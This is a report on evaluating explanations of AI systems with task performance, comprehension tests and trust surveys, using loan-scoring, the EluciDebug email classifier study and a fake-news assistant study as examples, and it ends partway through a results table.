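# Evaluating explanations of AI systems with task performance, comprehension tests and trust surveys

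## What the three kinds of test measure

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who work with them. Most current AI systems follow patterns learned from data rather than rules written by a programmer, so a doctor or bank clerk who receives an output cannot directly check how the system arrived at it. Researchers therefore build explanations, which in this report means any information shown to a person about why an AI system gave an output or how the system works.

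Researchers test explanations of AI systems on people in three ways. They measure task performance, which is how well a person does the job the system is meant to support when they have the AI's help. They set comprehension tests, made up of questions about the system that have right answers. They also use trust surveys, in which people rate how much they trust the system. These measures are distinct, and an explanation can improve one without changing the others, although many designers have expected explanation to lead to understanding, understanding to trust, and trust to better performance.

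### Five ways to explain one loan decision

*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people read too much into explanations, includes a lending scenario in which an AI scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. It computes the score from six facts about an applicant's finances, including the share of available credit already in use, the rate of on-time payments and the months since the last application for credit. A score of 50 or more means approval. Suppose that the bank treats the result as a recommendation and leaves the decision to a loan officer. An applicant has used 85% of her available credit, made 96% of her payments on time and applied for another loan two months ago. Her score is 42, so the AI recommends refusal.

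Feature attribution shows how much each part of the input counted towards the output. The officer might see that an average applicant scores 52, that heavy use of credit lowered this applicant's score by 14 points and the recent application lowered it by 5, and that her payment record raised it by 9. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that this was the most common type of explanation. Two methods for computing it, LIME and SHAP, appear throughout the literature. LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour on inputs similar to one case. SHAP calculates each feature's contribution with a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that SHAP's contributions, unlike LIME's,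 add up to the prediction.

The officer could instead see similar examples. In a sample explanation from *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022), the officer reads that the applicant's last repayment was two months late, which resembles the records of two earlier customers who failed to repay despite good conventional credit scores. IBM's web demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) uses the same idea, showing the officer a list of customers who resemble the applicant, with their repayment outcomes.

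A rule states the conditions for a decision, for example that a bank refuses an applicant if she has used more than 80% of her credit and applied elsewhere in the past six months. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) describes a loan model that converts entirely into sets of rules. A bank can read all the rules to see how the model behaves in general, which researchers call a global explanation, or give a refused applicant only the reasons that apply to her case, which they call a local explanation.

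A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. For example, if the applicant had used 60% of her credit instead of 85%, she would have reached 50. Counterfactuals appeal to applicants because they can sound like advice, but some are useless as advice. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the applicant would have got the loan if they had been 50 or younger.

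Written reasons explain a decision in sentences, as a colleague would. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), which applies language models to mortgage approval, argues that numerical attributions often fail to connect the facts of a case to the decision in a way that a broad audience can follow. Before current language models existed, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) proposed that if past loan officers had recorded their reasons, a system could learn to explain new cases in the same form and language. However, a fluent explanation can have little to do with the calculation that produced the score.

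Different people may want different types of explanation for the same decision. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes a credit-approval case in which data scientists get rules, loan officers see similar customers, and customers learn which factors would change their result. An explanation that fails with loan officers might therefore still help someone else, so anyone testing it has to specify whose decision it was meant to help.

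### Performance, comprehension and trust

For the loan officer, task performance is mostly accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right. An experimenter usually takes past loans whose outcome is on record, asks people to decide them again and counts the correct answers. Experimenters can also measure time and cost. The main argument for measuring performance is that a bank cares about it more directly than about comprehension or trust.

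The trouble is that accuracy can rise for poor reasons. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens when a person cannot tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Let p be the AI's accuracy and A the share of recommendations that the person follows. For yes-or-no decisions the expected accuracy is then

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

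If an AI is right 70% of the time, a loan officer who follows half of its recommendations at random gets 50% of the decisions right. An officer who follows 90% of them at random gets 66% right. An explanation that only makes officers follow the AI more often could therefore raise accuracy by 16 percentage points without helping them judge loans better.

Comprehension tests measure the officer's mental model, the internal picture of the system that a person uses to predict what it will do. In forward simulation, the officer sees a new applicant and predicts the AI's recommendation. In counterfactual simulation, the officer says what would have to change for the AI to approve. Rong and colleagues list several other tests, in which the officer identifies which facts the AI uses, says whether a better payment record raises the score, or predicts which applicants the AI will get wrong. They separate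 all of these from people's own impressions of how well they understand the system, because the two often disagree. A rating of the statement "I understand how the AI decides" therefore belongs with the surveys.

A good result on a comprehension test does not show that the officer can use the knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define forward simulation as predicting the model's output regardless of the true answer. An officer who has learned that the AI refuses everyone with a recent loan application will predict those refusals perfectly, but may never notice that many of the people refused would have repaid. Conversely, an officer who only vaguely understands the model can still catch an error because she knows something about the applicant that the model does not take as input.

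Trust surveys are the cheapest of the three to run. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind," on a seven-point scale. Other researchers use a single statement or an established questionnaire such as Trust in Automation.

Trust surveys measure an attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and note that people often trust systems that are not trustworthy. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system merits it. An explanation that exposes a bad model should lower trust ratings, but a study that counts higher trust as success would wrongly score that explanation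 as worse.

Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = .425 between participants' scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. The two are related, but far too weakly for a survey to replace observing what people do.

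### Who takes the test, and on what task

All three measures depend on who takes part and what they have to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, and later researchers have largely kept their terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, a bank's own loan officers might decide loan applications. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by one person helps another person do the same task.

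Human-grounded evaluation has lay people do a simplified version of the real task. Volunteers recruited online might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the AI's output from an explanation. This approach suits general questions, such as which format people understand fastest under time pressure, and it allows many more participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, or when a method is too immature to test on people.

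*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice. Twenty of them used lay participants or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

The choice of task is partly independent of the choice of participants. In a proxy task, participants predict or judge the AI. In an actual task, they make the decision the AI is meant to support and are free to ignore the explanation. A crowd worker who decides whether to grant a loan is doing the actual task without the expertise, while a loan officer who guesses the AI's score is an expert doing a proxy task. An experiment on judging the fat content of meals found that results on one kind of task need not carry over to the other.

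### Comparison groups

A score means little without a comparison. Suppose that loan officers decide 60% of cases correctly on their own and 67% when they have the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation alone could account for the entire seven-point gain. To measure the explanation's effect, the experimenter has to compare these officers with others who see the same recommendation without the explanation. If officers who see only the recommendation also reach 67%, the explanation has added nothing to accuracy.

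A full design therefore has three conditions: no AI, AI without explanation, and AI with explanation. The difference between the first two measures the effect of the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, put each of its 48 participants through all three conditions and balanced the order so that practice would not favour whichever came last. More often, researchers give each condition to a separate group, which avoids practice effects but takes more people. Some also add a placebo explanation, which is text or highlighting that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the system's reasoning. This checks whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence.

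The AI's own accuracy is another baseline, and measuring it requires no participants. It is the accuracy the bank would get by following every recommendation without an officer. Researchers call it complementarity when the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

### Measuring reliance

In any single case the AI is right or wrong, and the officer follows it or does not. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The simplest rates, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, need only the final decisions:

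over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates mix two situations. When an officer ends up agreeing with a wrong recommendation, the AI may have misled them into abandoning a correct judgement, or they may have held the same wrong opinion from the start, in which case the AI did not mislead them.

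Their remedy is to ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. The procedure comes from older psychological research on human advisers, in which a "judge" decides what to do with an "advisor's" opinion. In a simple version from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants submitted a first prediction of whether a student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then submitted a final prediction.

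*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ways to compare people's first and final answers. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is the distance a person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. An officer who first says 60, hears 40 and settles on 55 has a weight of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

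Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

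RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. In yes-or-no decisions, 1 − RAIR is the rate of under-reliance and 1 − RSR is the rate of over-reliance, this time counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Schoeffer and colleagues use the terms differently. They say a person over-relies when the share of all recommendations the person follows exceeds the AI's accuracy. Over-reliance figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, because their denominators can differ.

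### One hundred loans

In a hypothetical test, an AI is right on 70 of 100 past applications. Two groups of equally skilled officers judge the same cases. One group sees only the AI's recommendation, and the other also sees an explanation. Before seeing any advice, officers in both groups are right on 60 cases. They and the AI are both right on 45 cases, both wrong on 15, and disagree on the other 40. The example assumes that officers never change an answer the AI confirms.

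| | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 45 | 45 |
| Officer wrong, AI right (25 cases): officer switches | 10 | 19 |
| Officer right, AI wrong (15 cases): officer holds firm | 12 | 3 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **67** | **67** |
| RAIR | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% | 19 ÷ 25 = 76% |
| RSR | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| Over-reliance, final decisions only | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% |
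| Under-reliance, final decisions only | 15 ÷ 70 = 21% | 6 ÷ 70 = 9% |

The explanation changed the outcome of 18 decisions but had no net effect on accuracy. Officers with the explanation made nine more switches from a wrong answer to a right one than the other group, and nine more from a right answer to a wrong one. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 70.

The difference starts to matter when conditions change. Suppose the economy changes and the AI gets worse, so that the officer is now right in 25 of the 40 disagreements and the AI in 15. If the officers' habits stay the same, the group without explanations gets 45 + 6 + 20 = 71 decisions right, and the group with explanations gets about 61.

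Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical experiment in which two explanations each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%, again with an AI that is 70% accurate. With one explanation, people follow 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. The reviews were chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Highlighting raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR stayed near 70%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (54% and 56%), and average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. A trust survey alone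 would not have detected the one change in reliance that the study found. The result needs some caution, since people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

Other explanations raise one rate but lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than feature attribution and a lower RSR than no explanation, though the margins of error were wide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding from the gain that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

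Asking people for a first answer changes the task. Someone who has committed to a judgement may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept RAIR low in their experiment. Many real jobs also don't include this step. A loan officer, for example, typically finds the score already in the file. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues use a one-step task, and accept that they cannot see what the person would have decided alone. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer.

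## An email sorter that users could correct

EluciDebug is a prototype email program that sorts messages into folders by topic, explains each choice, and lets users correct it by editing the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built it for people like Alice, an imaginary engineer in their paper *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. She wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to a sports folder when they mention hockey and to a project folder when they concern work. In an ordinary program, she could only move messages one at a time and hope that the software learned to sort them by topic rather than sender. She has too few messages from Bob for that to work, and the hockey season may be over by the time she has enough. EluciDebug would let her specify which words matter for sorting the messages.

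Unlike a loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation, Alice has to improve the AI. Task performance here therefore means the quality of the classifier that a person ends up with.

### How the classifier sorts a message

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each topic it calculates a score:

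score = share of sorted messages in that topic × P(word 1 | topic) × P(word 2 | topic) × …

P(word | topic) is the probability of the word in messages on that topic. A word that occurs twice in the message counts twice. The topic with the highest score wins, and dividing its score by the sum of all the scores gives the classifier's confidence. The word probabilities come from counts in the messages already sorted:

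P(word | topic) = (occurrences of the word + p) ÷ (occurrences of all known words + the sum of their p values)

The number p is usually 1. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a topic would reduce that topic's score to zero.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, whose occurrences total 40 in the hockey folder and 40 in the baseball folder, and the two folders hold equal numbers of messages. "Stanley" occurs four times under hockey and never under baseball, so its probabilities are 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10 and 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02. "Player" occurs four times under hockey and five under baseball, which gives 0.10 and 0.12. A new message containing each word once scores 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0050 for hockey and 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.0012 for baseball, so the classifier predicts hockey with 81% confidence.

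Folder size can reverse that result. If the baseball folder held nine times as many messages as the hockey folder and the word probabilities stayed the same, hockey would score 0.0010 and baseball about 0.0022, so the sorter would put the same message in baseball with 68% confidence.

### An explanation that users could edit

When a user selects a message, EluciDebug shows why it assigned the message to a particular folder. It first displays a cloud of the relevant words, where each word's colour shows which topic it is evidence for and its size shows how strong that evidence is. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the folder sizes, and a final line combines the word evidence and folder sizes into the classifier's confidence.

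A separate panel lists every word in the classifier's vocabulary, with one bar per topic for each word. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance, which changes p. If a user raised p for "Stanley" under hockey from 1 to 11 in the example above, the word's probability there would rise from 0.10 to 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25, and the classifier's confidence in hockey would rise from 81% to 90%. A fixed p would matter less as the word counts grew, so the program rescales it to preserve the weight of the user's correction.

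Users can also put a message in the right folder, which researchers call labelling. After every action, arrows show where confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has just changed. An undo button reverses any number of edits to the word list.

### Earlier studies behind the design

Kulesza and several co-authors had spent five years testing other prototypes in separate studies. The group drew on these studies for its principles that an explanation should be sound, complete and not overwhelming, and that users should be able to correct the system through it. A news-checking assistant later came from planned rounds of design and testing instead.

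The terms "sound" and "complete" come from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The researchers gave 17 people song recommendations with one of four versions of an explanation on paper. The recommender combined 100 decision trees, so an explanation that mentioned a single feature of the song was unsound. One that showed only five of the 15 similar listeners behind a recommendation was incomplete. Participants with the most sound and complete version got three of the four best comprehension scores, while those with a sound but incomplete version scored among the worst. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from people who saw the oversimplified version. Only four or five people saw each version,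 so the study is weak evidence for a general principle.

A study of an earlier email sorter showed why completeness needs a limit. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), 22 students worked in pairs with a classifier that had about 6,000 adjustable words. The pairs averaged 29 difficulties in 40 minutes, and 40% of these were about choosing which words or messages to change. EluciDebug therefore starts with only the ten words that best separate the topics. Offline tests had found that the classifier did no better with 50 words.

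The undo button addresses the risk that users will make a system worse. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) asked 74 people to correct a program that categorised passages of interview-style transcripts, and compared four versions of its interface. Only one version, which showed how confident the program was and how its predictions were distributed, led to significantly better classifiers. Classifiers corrected with that version improved by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. A version with the same displays plus more detail about the program's logic brought no significant improvement, which fits poorly with the later advice to make explanations complete.

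The 2015 paper argues for explanations on the grounds that people who understand a system can control it better, citing *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012). In that study, 62 people used a music recommender over five days, and about half first had an extra 15 minutes of teaching about how it worked. The teaching improved comprehension, but people's comprehension at the end did not predict how satisfied they were with their playlists and had little relation to whether they thought the effort worthwhile. Those whose comprehension improved most over the five days found the effort more worthwhile, though this accounted for only 7% of the variation in people's answers.

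### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people from a university and the local community, excluding anyone who had gone beyond an introductory programming course. The 40 people in the treatment group used the full version of EluciDebug. The 37 in the control group used a version without the explanations or word-editing tools, so they could correct the classifier only by labelling messages.

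The messages came from two public discussion groups, one on hockey and one on baseball, which share words such as "team" and "player". The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 were unsorted. A researcher showed participants how to use the program without telling them how it made predictions. They practised for three minutes on messages about medicine and outer space, then had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as they could.

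### Building and scoring the comprehension test

After the task, participants took a paper test on two new topics, swimming and tennis, so they couldn't answer by remembering particular hockey messages. They received three short messages and were told that the classifier had learned only from these. A second sheet had 12 new messages of one or two sentences each. For each one, participants wrote which topic the classifier would choose and why.

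Kulesza and colleagues wrote the 12 messages so that a single component of the classifier decided each of them. In some it was an obvious word, as "hockey" would be for a message about hockey. In others it was a subtle word, which had no natural link to the topic but happened to appear in the training messages. If the only training message about tennis mentioned Tuesday, for instance, "Tuesday" would count as evidence for tennis. In the rest it was the relative size of the folders. A person with a poor mental model can use common sense to get the messages with obvious words right, so the other messages reveal more about how well someone understands the classifier.

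With two topics, a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers therefore scored only the reasons, not the predicted topics. They gave two points for a correct reason and one for a partly correct one, for a maximum of 24. The grader did not know which group a participant belonged to.

The group's earlier studies handled guessing differently. In the 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues asked six multiple-choice questions about how to steer the recommender. For each question, participants also said how many of the four options they could rule out. The researchers converted this number into a confidence value from 1 to 4, which they added to the score for a right answer and subtracted for a wrong one. Scores could therefore range from −24, for someone fully confident and wrong on every question, to +24. In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues counted participants' correct statements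 about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Multiple choice is quicker to mark and needs no judgement from a grader, but written reasons show which part of the system a person has misunderstood.

The 2012 study also shows why testing people's understanding is better than asking them about it. Over five days, the participants without extra teaching became more confident that they understood the recommender (from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7), but their test scores did not change significantly.

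### Results

The treatment group scored 52% higher on the comprehension test. About three quarters of the difference came from subtle words.

| What decided the message | Maximum | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| **Total, as published** | **24** | **10.4** | **15.8** |

Only the differences in subtle words and in the total were statistically significant. Most people in both groups answered no folder-size question correctly, even though every explanation in the treatment version included a chart of folder sizes. Kulesza and colleagues could not tell whether the chart failed to convey the idea or people never looked at it.

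They measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there, with recall, the share of messages belonging to the topic that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The treatment group's classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group. Treatment participants labelled an average of 47 messages, added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted importance 18.3 times, while control participants labelled an average of 182 messages. Each action in the treatment group improved F1 by 0.34 percentage points, about twice the control group's 0.16.

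Participants also rated how helpful the program was, with averages of 4.8 out of 6 in the treatment group and 4.3 in the control group. Kulesza and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire from the 1980s in which people rate how demanding a task felt. Its items include mental demand, effort and frustration, and the researchers' 2013 study used 21-point scales for them. Because the ratings are subjective, they can't show how hard people actually worked.

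The 2015 study found no evidence of a difference in workload between the two groups. This doesn't show that the workload was the same, because a study of 77 people can miss a modest difference. The questionnaire can detect when an explanation adds to workload, however. In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues found that participants reported significantly more frustration, mental demand and effort with the version that added only details of the program's logic.

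### When the classifier used every word

Text classifiers often use most or all of the words in their training messages, but EluciDebug used a short list. Kulesza and colleagues therefore retrained each participant's classifier after the experiment, using every word in the messages that person had labelled. This reversed the result, with the control group averaging an F1 of 0.94 and the treatment group 0.87.

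The retraining used people's labels and discarded their edits to the word list. This favoured the control group, mostly because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. After equal numbers of actions, the control group was never ahead. Editing words therefore looks most useful to someone like Alice, who has few messages to label. Labelling messages with an ordinary classifier worked better for people who had plenty of messages and half an hour to label them. The editing tools may have drawn people away from labelling. Three treatment participants labelled nothing, while the least active control participant labelled 56 messages.

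The figures also leave some doubt about whether the edits improved the sorting. When the sorter used every word and only the treatment group's labels, its F1 was 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 it reached with the same people's labels and edits. Kulesza and colleagues report no test of that difference.

### How much the explanation contributed

Treatment participants saw explanations and could also edit the word list, and the editing alone might have produced their better classifiers. A person who follows sport can add "goalie" to the hockey words without knowing how the program weighs evidence. The edits also left the treatment group's classifiers with about 36 words on average, while the control group's always had ten. To separate the effects, an experimenter would need two more groups, one with explanations but no editing and one with editing but no explanations.

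*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reported two experiments much closer to that design. Both also used hockey and baseball messages and a naive Bayes classifier, and each had 180 participants recruited online. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words in each message highlighted. With or without highlighting, a third of participants could give no corrections, a third labelled messages, and a third named the three words that ought to matter.

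In the first experiment, the classifier started at 76.5% accuracy. Labels raised this to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing people explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, apparently because they showed that the classifier relied on poorly chosen words. This reaction may have been sensible, since the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time. When Smith-Renner and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier that was 94.4% accurate, explanations had no overall effect on trust.

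These results suggest, but don't establish, that EluciDebug's benefits came mostly from letting users make corrections. Participants in the 2020 study corrected 20 messages without seeing the classifier respond, whereas EluciDebug updated after every edit. The highlighting was also a much simpler explanation than EluciDebug's, with no information about folder sizes. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it.

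The comprehension result has a different weakness, because the two groups had different materials during the 2015 test. Treatment participants had a sheet listing the important words for swimming and tennis, similar to the panel in the program, while control participants had only the three training messages. Such a sheet would help most with the subtle words, where most of the gain occurred. The score therefore partly measures how well people can read an explanation, and is weaker evidence of the mental model they take away from it. One could still defend the sheet on the grounds that real users would also have the explanation in front of them. A word list doesn't help with questions about folder sizes, and on those the treatment group averaged 1.8 points out of 8. The comparison would have been fairer if both groups or neither had been given the sheet.

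Kulesza and colleagues also found that people with higher comprehension scores tended to produce better classifiers (a rank correlation of 0.28), and concluded that participants had benefited from what they learned. But they calculated this correlation across all 77 people, and the treatment group had higher averages on both measures, so some correlation would appear even if understanding had made no difference to anyone's classifier. It would be more informative to test whether, among the 40 people who had the editing tools, those who understood the program better also corrected it better.

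## A news-checking assistant designed in rounds

The ideas behind EluciDebug came from separate studies of other prototypes. In iterative prototyping, by contrast, a team builds a rough version of a single system, then repeatedly tests it on people and revises it. The early tests, called formative studies, are small and guide changes to the design. A summative study is larger and evaluates the finished design.

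*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes a year-long project in which eight university researchers designed an assistant in rounds. They built it for a website where people read and share news. The assistant predicts whether a story is true or fake and explains its prediction. The team designed it for ordinary readers, who know little about AI and don't analyse news for a living.

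### Design and evaluation in three layers

Mohseni and colleagues divide the work into three nested layers and pair each design step with its own evaluation.

| Layer | What the team designs | What it evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| System goals | The purpose of the explanations and what they should cover | Task performance, trust and reliance |
| Interface | How the explanations look and respond | Users' understanding, satisfaction and mental models |
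| Algorithm | The model and the method that explains it | Whether the model has learned sensible patterns, and whether the explanations match the model |

A team designs from the top of this table down, because the goals determine what the interface has to show and therefore what the algorithm has to produce. It evaluates from the bottom up, because a fault in the algorithm affects everything above it. If the assistant highlights words that the model barely used, readers will misunderstand the model however clear the highlighting is, and the team may wrongly blame the interface.

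### Goals, sketches and mock-ups

The team wanted the explanations to improve readers' reliance on the assistant and their mental models of it. It expected readers to trust an assistant that gave explanations, and hoped they would learn its weaknesses well enough to give the developers useful feedback. These two outcomes can conflict, because finding a weakness may lower trust.

To decide what to explain, the team read earlier research on detecting false stories and on how people use news feeds. The candidates included important words, supporting articles and the credibility of sources. The interface designers then worked with the machine-learning designers to determine which of these the models could supply.

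The interface designers sketched several layouts and turned the best three into mock-ups, each with a different arrangement of stories, steps and explanations. They watched a few people use the mock-ups, interviewed them afterwards, and kept the design that participants found easiest to understand. Interviews suit this stage because they can reveal what has gone wrong, while a low trust rating would only show that something had. For example, a single interview can expose that a reader thinks a bar shows how truthful an article is, when it shows how much the article counted towards the prediction.

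Other teams have used early rounds in the same way. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) spent about six months sketching and prototyping *ConceptExplainer*, a tool that shows non-experts which visual patterns an image classifier relies on. An early version drew each pattern as a point on a map, but the points overlapped and users would have had trouble selecting groups of them, so the researchers replaced the map with a grid of hexagons.

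### Trying out explanations on cards

A team can start even earlier, before it has any software, by using the paper cards from *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021). The cards cover 12 kinds of information, including feature attribution, similar examples, counterfactuals, rules and the AI's overall accuracy. To make a card, the designer takes a template such as a bar chart, picks features that suit the task, and fills in invented values.

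Jin and colleagues tried the cards on 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI. The tasks were estimating a house price, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to identify birds for an exam. Before seeing any cards, participants said what explanation they would want. They then chose the most useful cards for a particular purpose, such as finding out how to lower their diabetes risk, and ranked and combined them. They could also alter a card or draw a new one. Sessions averaged 67 minutes.

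The researchers revised the cards after only five interviews. They marked the user's own case on the graphs, and dropped a version that presented rules as a table because people found it hard to interpret. In later sessions, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of how two features interact, and some thought the rules were instructions people had given to the AI.

Everyone understood feature attribution easily, but some people drew unsupported conclusions from it. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the AI's diabetes prediction and planned to change what she ate instead of going to the gym. The chart showed what influenced the prediction, but it gave no evidence about which change would do more for her health.

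Cards can show whether people understand a format and what they would want it for, but not whether people will notice the AI's errors, because the values are invented rather than produced by a working AI.

### Revising the assistant

After the mock-ups, the news team ran small studies with a repeated-measures design, in which each participant tried several explanations in one session.

Some of the changes that followed were to the algorithm. The team reviewed the explanations itself and, as a result, removed mislabelled stories and unrelated articles from the training data, which improved the model. The first tests of the interface showed that highlighting words with very low scores put readers off, so the team hid those words. It also had to reconcile explanations that contradicted each other, because the assistant combined four models.

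### The large study

The results are in a companion paper, *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped 19 who had rushed or barely used the interface, which left about 40 people for each of five versions:

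- no assistant
- the assistant's prediction and confidence, without an explanation
- the prediction with a heatmap that coloured words by their importance
- the prediction with charts of how much each related article and its source counted
- the prediction with both kinds of explanation

Participants went through a queue of stories until they had shared 12 that they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half of the stories in the queue were fake, and every version of the assistant was wrong about one story in four. Participants never learned which stories were true.

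The researchers used four main measures:

- **Reported trust:** participants estimated the assistant's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100%.
- **Agreement:** the share of a participant's decisions to share or report a story in which they had looked at the assistant's prediction and gone along with it.
- **Truthfulness:** the share of the 12 shared stories that were true.
- **Guessing accuracy:** for the last four stories, participants guessed whether the assistant would call the story true or fake before they saw its prediction. This is forward simulation.

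### Truthfulness and guessing

Without the assistant, 68.4% of the stories people shared were true. With the assistant and both kinds of explanation, the figure was 75.1%, a gain of 6.7 percentage points that was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Adding explanations to the assistant's predictions did not significantly improve the result. Someone who shared only stories that the assistant labelled true would also have reached about 75%.

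Guessing accuracy was highest with both explanations (62.2%) and lowest with the heatmap (54.7%). That difference was significant, but no version with explanations differed significantly from the prediction alone.

A participant could get a similar score without understanding the assistant at all. Suppose people judge 68.4% of stories correctly, as the results without the assistant roughly suggest, and use their own opinion of a story as their guess. If their errors are unrelated to the assistant's, they will match its prediction in

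0.684 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.25 = 59%

of cases. Kulesza and colleagues had avoided this problem with EluciDebug by scoring people's reasons instead of their predictions.

Participants in the news study also described the assistant's reasoning. Among those who saw the heatmap, 63.5% mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the prediction. The heatmap group had learned something about what the assistant used, even though they were the worst at guessing its output. One participant twice believed they understood the assistant, then thought they had guessed only one prediction in four correctly.

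### Trust and agreement

| Version | Estimated accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 53.1% | about 70% |
| Word heatmap | 45.6% | 51% |
| Article and source charts | 58.7% | about 70% |
| Both explanations | 50.4% | about 70% |

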